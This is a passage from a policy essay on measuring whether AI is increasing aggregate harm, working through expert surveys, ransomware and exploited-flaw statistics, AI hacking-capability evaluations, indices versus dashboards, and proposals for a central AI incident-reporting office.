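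The cyber models hold defences constant as AI improves and treat the factors as independent. But profitable attacks attract more criminals, and heavy losses make companies spend more on defence. An expert who guessed the yearly damage directly could allow for both effects, but nobody could then check which assumptions produced the answer. SaferAI, which developed the models, had not yet tested them against real losses.

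The worst problem with modelling rare catastrophes is that a model includes only the scenarios its builders thought of. Geer notes that even someone who fully understood the Nimda worm's five methods of spreading would not have predicted how fast it spread, because nobody had modelled the methods together.

### Asking experts

Surveys can cover catastrophes that nobody has modelled. In the largest recent example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons.

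The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies added no new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
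| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The historical record cannot rule out these numbers. Johansmeyer's dataset has no cyber event that reached $100 billion in 27 years, but the upper limit on the rate of such events is 0.11 a year, which would mean a 43% chance of at least one in the next five years.

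The numbers may still be inaccurate. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of good forecasts, and some had nominated themselves. They rated only risks in their own fields, which they may find especially worrying. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. They also say the panel's answers broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but a difference that large could mean a figure of about 2% instead of 21%.

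The percentages can't be added up either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the same few events accounted for all the risks, the overall chance could be little more than 21.5%. The survey did not collect estimates of the overall chance, which a government would need to track the total risk.

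A repeat of the survey would be more useful than the first round, because even a panel that is always too pessimistic could notice a change in risk. The repeat would need the same experts, the same definitions and a new five-year period. The researchers could also ask each expert to predict something measurable, such as the next year's fraud losses, and check whether the best forecasters gave lower or higher chances of catastrophe than the rest.

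## Combining the indicators into a verdict

No single indicator tracks aggregate risk, so any verdict has to combine several. Someone who sees the figures before deciding how to combine them can usually find a combination that supports what they already believed. A statistics office could guard against this by making its main choices before it looks at any data:

1. Write down the harm, the population and the period.
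2. Choose an indicator for each factor of the risk formula, and one for total harm.
3. State what result would count as rising or falling.
4. Correct the figures for changes in reporting and exposure.
5. Compare sources that collect their data separately.
6. Give a verdict with a level of confidence, or say that the data do not support one.

Mengesha and colleagues provide a template for the question: how many harmful events happen in each period among a given group of subjects with a given opportunity for harm? A question can be too narrow. For example, one about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would match few recorded incidents but nearly match many others, such as attempts and adult deaths. Many near matches suggest that the office should widen the question.

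Mengesha and colleagues also rank the evidence, with direct measurement first, a combination of partial sources second, and expert judgement third. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. The verdict gets the same confidence level as the weakest estimate behind it, so excellent data on crashes can't make up for a guess about mileage.

A change should count as real only if it is larger than the known errors in the data. Mengesha and colleagues treat changes of less than about 5% as flat, but ransomware figures need a wider margin. Chainalysis first put ransom payments for 2024 at $813 million and later raised the figure by about 10%, to $892 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. A revision of that size could easily turn a small fall into a small rise.

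### Applying the steps to cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a good test of the procedure because many companies publish figures about them. An office could compare what intrusions and ransomware cost organisations worldwide in 2024 and 2025, and ask how much of any change was due to AI. It could use figures from the first half of 2026 as an early sign of what happened after 2025. Scams against individuals would need a separate verdict.

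The office might call the total cost "rising" if two separately collected estimates each rose by more than 10%, and "falling" if both fell by more than 10%. If both stayed within 10%, it would report "no clear change", and for any other result, "cannot tell". To blame AI for a rise, the office would also need evidence that attacks using AI had grown faster than similar attacks without it, or had become more damaging by comparison.

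Anyone who sets these rules now has already seen most of the figures, so applying the rules to those figures illustrates the method but does not test it fairly. A real office would publish its rules for 2027 before the year began.

Few of the ideal indicators exist, so the office would have to use substitutes:

| Part of the formula | Ideal indicator | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| N × a, attempted attacks that use AI | All attempts, including failures | Victims that ransomware gangs name |
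| m, the chance that safeguards miss them | Success rate across the models attackers use | Tests of individual models |
| h, the chance that harm follows | Share of attempts that do damage | Share of ransomware attacks that lock files, and how fast attackers exploit new flaws |
| s, severity | Full cost per victim | Average recovery cost in a survey |
| R, total harm | Total cost to all victims | Ransom payments |

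### Exploited flaws

*State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck found 884 software flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2025. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives 495 for the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 239 for the same half-year and puts the number on the US government's official list at 82. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports a rise of up to 40% in the second quarter. The highest count for the half-year is six times the lowest, and the higher growth rate is up to four times the lower.

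Some of the growth in VulnCheck's count comes from better reporting. A third of the 495 flaws were in content management systems, which people use to run websites. Garrity links the growth since 2024 to companies that began registering many more flaws in add-ons for WordPress, one of these systems. Two of those companies, Patchstack and Wordfence, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws.

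Correcting for exposure is harder because the number of published flaws is a poor measure of it. That number grew by 45% in six months, so the ratio of exploited to published flaws fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. But if researchers publish twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the ratio halves while a hospital faces just as many attacks.

It is also unclear whether attackers are getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. Yet the share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, then fell to 23.4%. The number exploited within 31 days stayed at about 200. The shorter median therefore depends on a few dozen flaws that attackers first exploited in the second and third months after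 publication.

To look for a direct effect of AI, Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with its help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. Garrity concludes that the dangers of AI hacking have been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. But researchers found and reported most of these flaws. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to say so, and many of the 1,061 were too recent for attackers to have had much time to use them. The figure is good evidence that publishing AI-found flaws has not yet caused a wave of attacks, but weak evidence about how criminals use AI.

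### Ransomware victims, payments and costs

Ransomware gangs run websites where they name their victims and threaten to publish stolen files. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 977 new victims on these sites in the first quarter of 2024, a record 2,416 in the last quarter of 2025, and 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026. Flashpoint counted 6,256 in the first half of 2026, up 32%. Chainalysis reported that claimed attacks grew 50% in 2025.

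All these counts come from the criminals' own claims, so they are closer to one source than to three. If gangs exaggerated more, every count would rise. A victim that paid quickly might not appear in any of them.

Payments are a better check because they don't depend on what the gangs claim. Chainalysis first estimated payments at $813 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025, a rise of 0.9%. It expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million eventually, which would also be about 0.9% above the revised total for 2024. By the office's rule, payments did not clearly change. Many reports described a fall of 8%, but that compares the early estimate for 2025 with the revised one for 2024. Flashpoint also reports the 8% fall, but its figures match those of Chainalysis, so they don't count as separate confirmation.

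The share of ransomware victims who pay is disputed. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's figures as 63.8% for 2024 and 28% for 2025. The median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000. But in *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, 48% of organisations whose files had been locked said they paid, close to the average of the past four years. Both figures could be right, because a survey of organisations and a list of names on criminals' websites cover different victims. A government that had only the Chainalysis figures might conclude that its advice not to pay was working.

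Sophos also found that attacks became more damaging. Attackers managed to lock files in 56% of cases, up from 50% a year earlier, and the average cost of recovery rose by 11% to $1.7 million. If the number of victims really grew by 50%, the total cost of recovery rose by about two thirds:

1.5 × 1.11 ≈ 1.67

Even if the gangs exaggerate a good deal, this estimate still shows a rise in total cost. The share of their claims that are real would have to have fallen by about 40% in a year to cancel the increase. The assumption that the new victims resemble those Sophos surveyed is weaker. If gangs moved to much smaller companies, the number of victims could grow by half while the total cost hardly changed.

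Breach investigations also suggest a rise. Mengesha and colleagues report that Verizon analysed 12,195 confirmed breaches in the year to October 2024 and more than 22,000 in the following year. But the organisations that supply Verizon's data change every year, and nobody has worked out how much of the increase came from new suppliers.

### Losses that mention AI

The FBI began reporting separately on AI in cybercrime in its 2025 figures. Its figures on investment scams fall outside the office's question, but they show how little can be concluded from an AI label. Losses from these scams rose from $6.57 billion in 2024 to $8.65 billion in 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues. About 4,400 of the 73,000 complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, and those victims lost $632 million.

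Even if AI caused all the losses in complaints that mention it, and there were no such losses in 2024, they would explain only 30% of the increase in losses. The true share could be larger if many victims did not realize that scammers had used AI, or close to zero if the scammers would have stolen the money anyway. There is no equivalent figure for 2024, so the FBI's data do not show whether complaints that mention AI are increasing.

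### What Claude Mythos Preview adds

The evidence that AI has become better at hacking is much stronger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Government tests show the same thing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement on multi-step attacks. In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. It shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*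 (2026).

According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was clearly better than its predecessors at exploiting known flaws, but its improvement at finding new ones is less certain. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already searched the code with other AI tools.

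None of this shows that AI has increased harm. Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview only in April 2026, so it can hardly explain attacks in 2025. The number of victims on the gangs' websites had more than doubled before Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview is better evidence about what may happen once criminals can use equally capable models.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also treats it as a warning. Its report *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. But *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws.

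### The verdict on cyberattacks

| Question | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has AI become better at hacking? | Yes | High |
| Are attackers exploiting more flaws? | Probably somewhat more | Low |
| Do ransomware gangs claim more victims? | Yes | High |
| Did ransom payments rise in 2025? | No clear change | Medium |
| Did the total cost of attacks rise in 2025? | Cannot tell, but a rise is more likely than a fall | Low |
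| Has AI increased the harm? | Cannot tell | None |

The total cost gets "cannot tell" because the rule requires two separate estimates and there is only one rough calculation. Victims' claims, recovery costs and confirmed breaches all rose, so one could reasonably object that the rule is too strict, and for that reason the table also shows which way the evidence leans. The rule still stands, because relaxing it after seeing the result would defeat its purpose.

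The effect of AI is even harder to isolate. No public source records which breaches involved AI, so in their study of large financial companies, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now use it in some way. The assumption is plausible, but it leaves no non-AI attacks to compare against.

Four kinds of missing data would do most to change the verdict:

- the number of attempted attacks, including failures
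- what AI did, if anything, in each attack that investigators examined
- the full cost of attacks to the same group of organisations every year
- the trend in similar attacks that made little or no use of AI

The last of these matters most for the question about AI. Suppose the cost of attacks that used AI heavily rose by 60% in a year and the cost of similar attacks that used little AI rose by 50%. AI might then explain a small part of the 60% rise. If the second figure were 5%, AI would be the likely cause of most of the 60% rise, unless the criminals who adopted AI were already the most successful ones.

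### Why a single index misleads

A minister given six answers about one kind of harm will probably ask for a single number. An index is easy to report and to compare across years, but its makers have to weigh the evidence on readers' behalf, and small choices in how they weigh it can determine the answer.

VulnCheck's two measures of speed move in opposite directions when both are indexed to start at 100. If a fall in the median from 120 to 80 days means that attackers became 50% faster, the first measure rises to 150. The second, the share of flaws exploited by publication day, falls to 81.

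| How to build the index | Early 2026 (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 115 |
| Equal weights, but counting the change from 120 to 80 days as a 33% increase in speed | 107 |
| Four times as much weight on exploitation by publication day | 95 |

All three versions are defensible, but two show that the danger rose and one shows that it fell.

An index can also hide a serious problem in one domain behind smaller improvements elsewhere. If an index gives equal weight to five kinds of AI harm, and four fall by 30% while the risk from biological weapons doubles, it falls from 100 to 96. A government relying on the index could then conclude that AI has become safer.

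People who have to improve an index will look for the easiest way to do it. For example, if companies published flaws sooner, the share exploited by publication day would fall even if attackers struck on the same dates. Earlier publication might help defenders, but the index would improve even if it didn't.

An index works better when all its parts measure roughly the same thing. Epoch AI's index is a good example because it covers only hacking ability and Epoch AI lists the adjustments. On one test, the designers thought only 60% to 70% of the tasks were possible, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. It then checked that any ceiling of 50% or more would give similar results. But most of the tests concern exploiting flaws, so the index could not show whether Mythos Preview was better at finding them.

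### A dashboard by domain

A dashboard shows a separate verdict for each kind of harm, along with the level of confidence in that verdict and any missing data. Healey and Jain use one for cybersecurity that keeps threat, vulnerability and consequence separate. If they had combined the three, better defences would have cancelled out growing losses in the average.

Politicians can quote whichever indicator on a dashboard suits them, and with enough indicators some will move by chance. If an office tracks 20 independent indicators that aren't changing, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. It would help to name one main measure of harm for each domain in advance and use the others only to explain it.

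A dashboard can still support an overall verdict in some cases. If harm falls in every domain, total risk falls whatever the weights. If the domains move in opposite directions, the office can publish the relative weight at which the verdict would change. For example, if fraud losses fall by $500 million while deaths rise by 40, total harm has fallen only for someone who values preventing a death at less than $12.5 million. Readers can then apply their own values instead of accepting the weights built into a composite index.

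Even this depends on having an estimate for every domain. If the verdict for one domain is "cannot tell", as with cyberattacks, the overall verdict is also "cannot tell" unless the office can show that domain is too small to matter.

### Indicators from ecology

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026), which Geist, Meyer and colleagues wrote with the policy institute RAND, proposes three indicators of a different kind, derived from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. These models suit AI in one respect, because they describe how populations grow and affect each other, whereas an ordinary dashboard treats its indicators as separate.

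Population models could give early warning of rising risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that each AI-run scam operation inspires or funds an average of 1.2 new ones before the police shut it down. After ten generations there would be about six times as many operations. If faster policing cut the average to 0.9, the number would instead fall by about two thirds. An office that knew the average could predict the growth while there were still only a few operations, before losses were large enough to notice.

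But a growth rate doesn't measure harm. A fast-growing population of petty scammers may do less damage than a stable group of expert hackers. Estimating the average would also require knowing how many operations exist and which ones led to others, and police and AI companies seldom know either. Ecological indicators could therefore add an early warning to a dashboard but not replace its measures of harm.

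### Who holds the data

Most of the data that could settle the question about cyberattacks already exist, but in different organisations.

| Who has the data | What they would have to disclose |
|---|---|
| AI developers and companies that host open models | Hacking operations they detect, how far each one got, and the share of planted cases they catch |
| Insurers | Number of policies, number of claims and final cost of each claim |
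| Companies that investigate breaches | Evidence of AI use, from a fixed group of clients |
| Police | Which models they find on seized computers |
| Governments | Totals from compulsory reports, by the date of the incident |

Insurers' data would be especially useful because the number of policies measures exposure and the claims show the cost. The data would leave out uninsured victims, many of them small. Governments could also publish more of what they already know. Healey and Jain suggest that the United States release yearly figures on how often it declares a "significant cyber incident".

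Companies have a strong reason to keep quiet about incidents because, as McGregor explains, a detailed internal account of how an AI system hurt someone is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could make products safer, but it wouldn't help outsiders learn how much harm the products do.

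### One central office or many

Unlike scattered sources, a single office could use the same definition of an incident every year and match reports about the same victim. Matching would remove duplicates and help to estimate how many incidents no source had recorded. The office would also have no products to sell, whereas most of the companies whose figures appear above do.

Under European law, companies report serious incidents to national authorities or to the EU's AI Office, depending on the type of system. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine or publish these reports.

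But a central office would hold the names of victims and details of unfixed flaws, so hackers would try to break into it. A hostile government could cut its budget or change its definitions, and there might be no other data series to expose the change. A single set of definitions might also fit some harms badly. McGregor warns that specialists in computer security and product safety have different priorities and methods, and that forcing either group to use the other's rules slows reporting.

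McGregor originally planned for companies and governments each to collect their own incident data and share it, but they have done less of this than McGregor hoped. Voluntary sharing among equals therefore looks like a weak alternative, at least while openness can lead to costly lawsuits.

A compromise would leave detailed records with the organisations that already have them. A small central office would write the definitions, collect anonymised records in a common format, audit a random sample and publish the verdicts. It could match reports without learning victims' names by giving each victim a code that every organisation used. Hackers would find less worth stealing at the office, and outsiders could check a suspicious total against the original records. The office would still need legal power to demand the data, and companies would want a promise that their reports could not be used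 against them in court. That promise should cover only the report, because injured people would otherwise lose evidence they need.

McGregor thinks governments should begin with security incidents. Governments have shared data on software flaws for decades, and companies generally accept that this helps everyone. Collecting data on harmful products is more contentious, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority to do it remains in dispute. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define terms for many kinds of AI incident and set out a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary steps.

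Starting with security incidents is sensible, but a collection limited to them would leave out harms such as chatbots that encourage suicide. McGregor therefore wants any such collection to be labeled "AI security incidents". Without that label, readers could easily mistake a fall in hacking for a fall in AI risk.

Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people working on AI risk, and 42 said they would use a dashboard of trends if they could trust it. They wanted reproducible methods, clear rules about what counts, and an open account of the gaps. A small office could meet those conditions for a few harms before any new reporting law takes effect, though many of its first verdicts would probably be "cannot tell".
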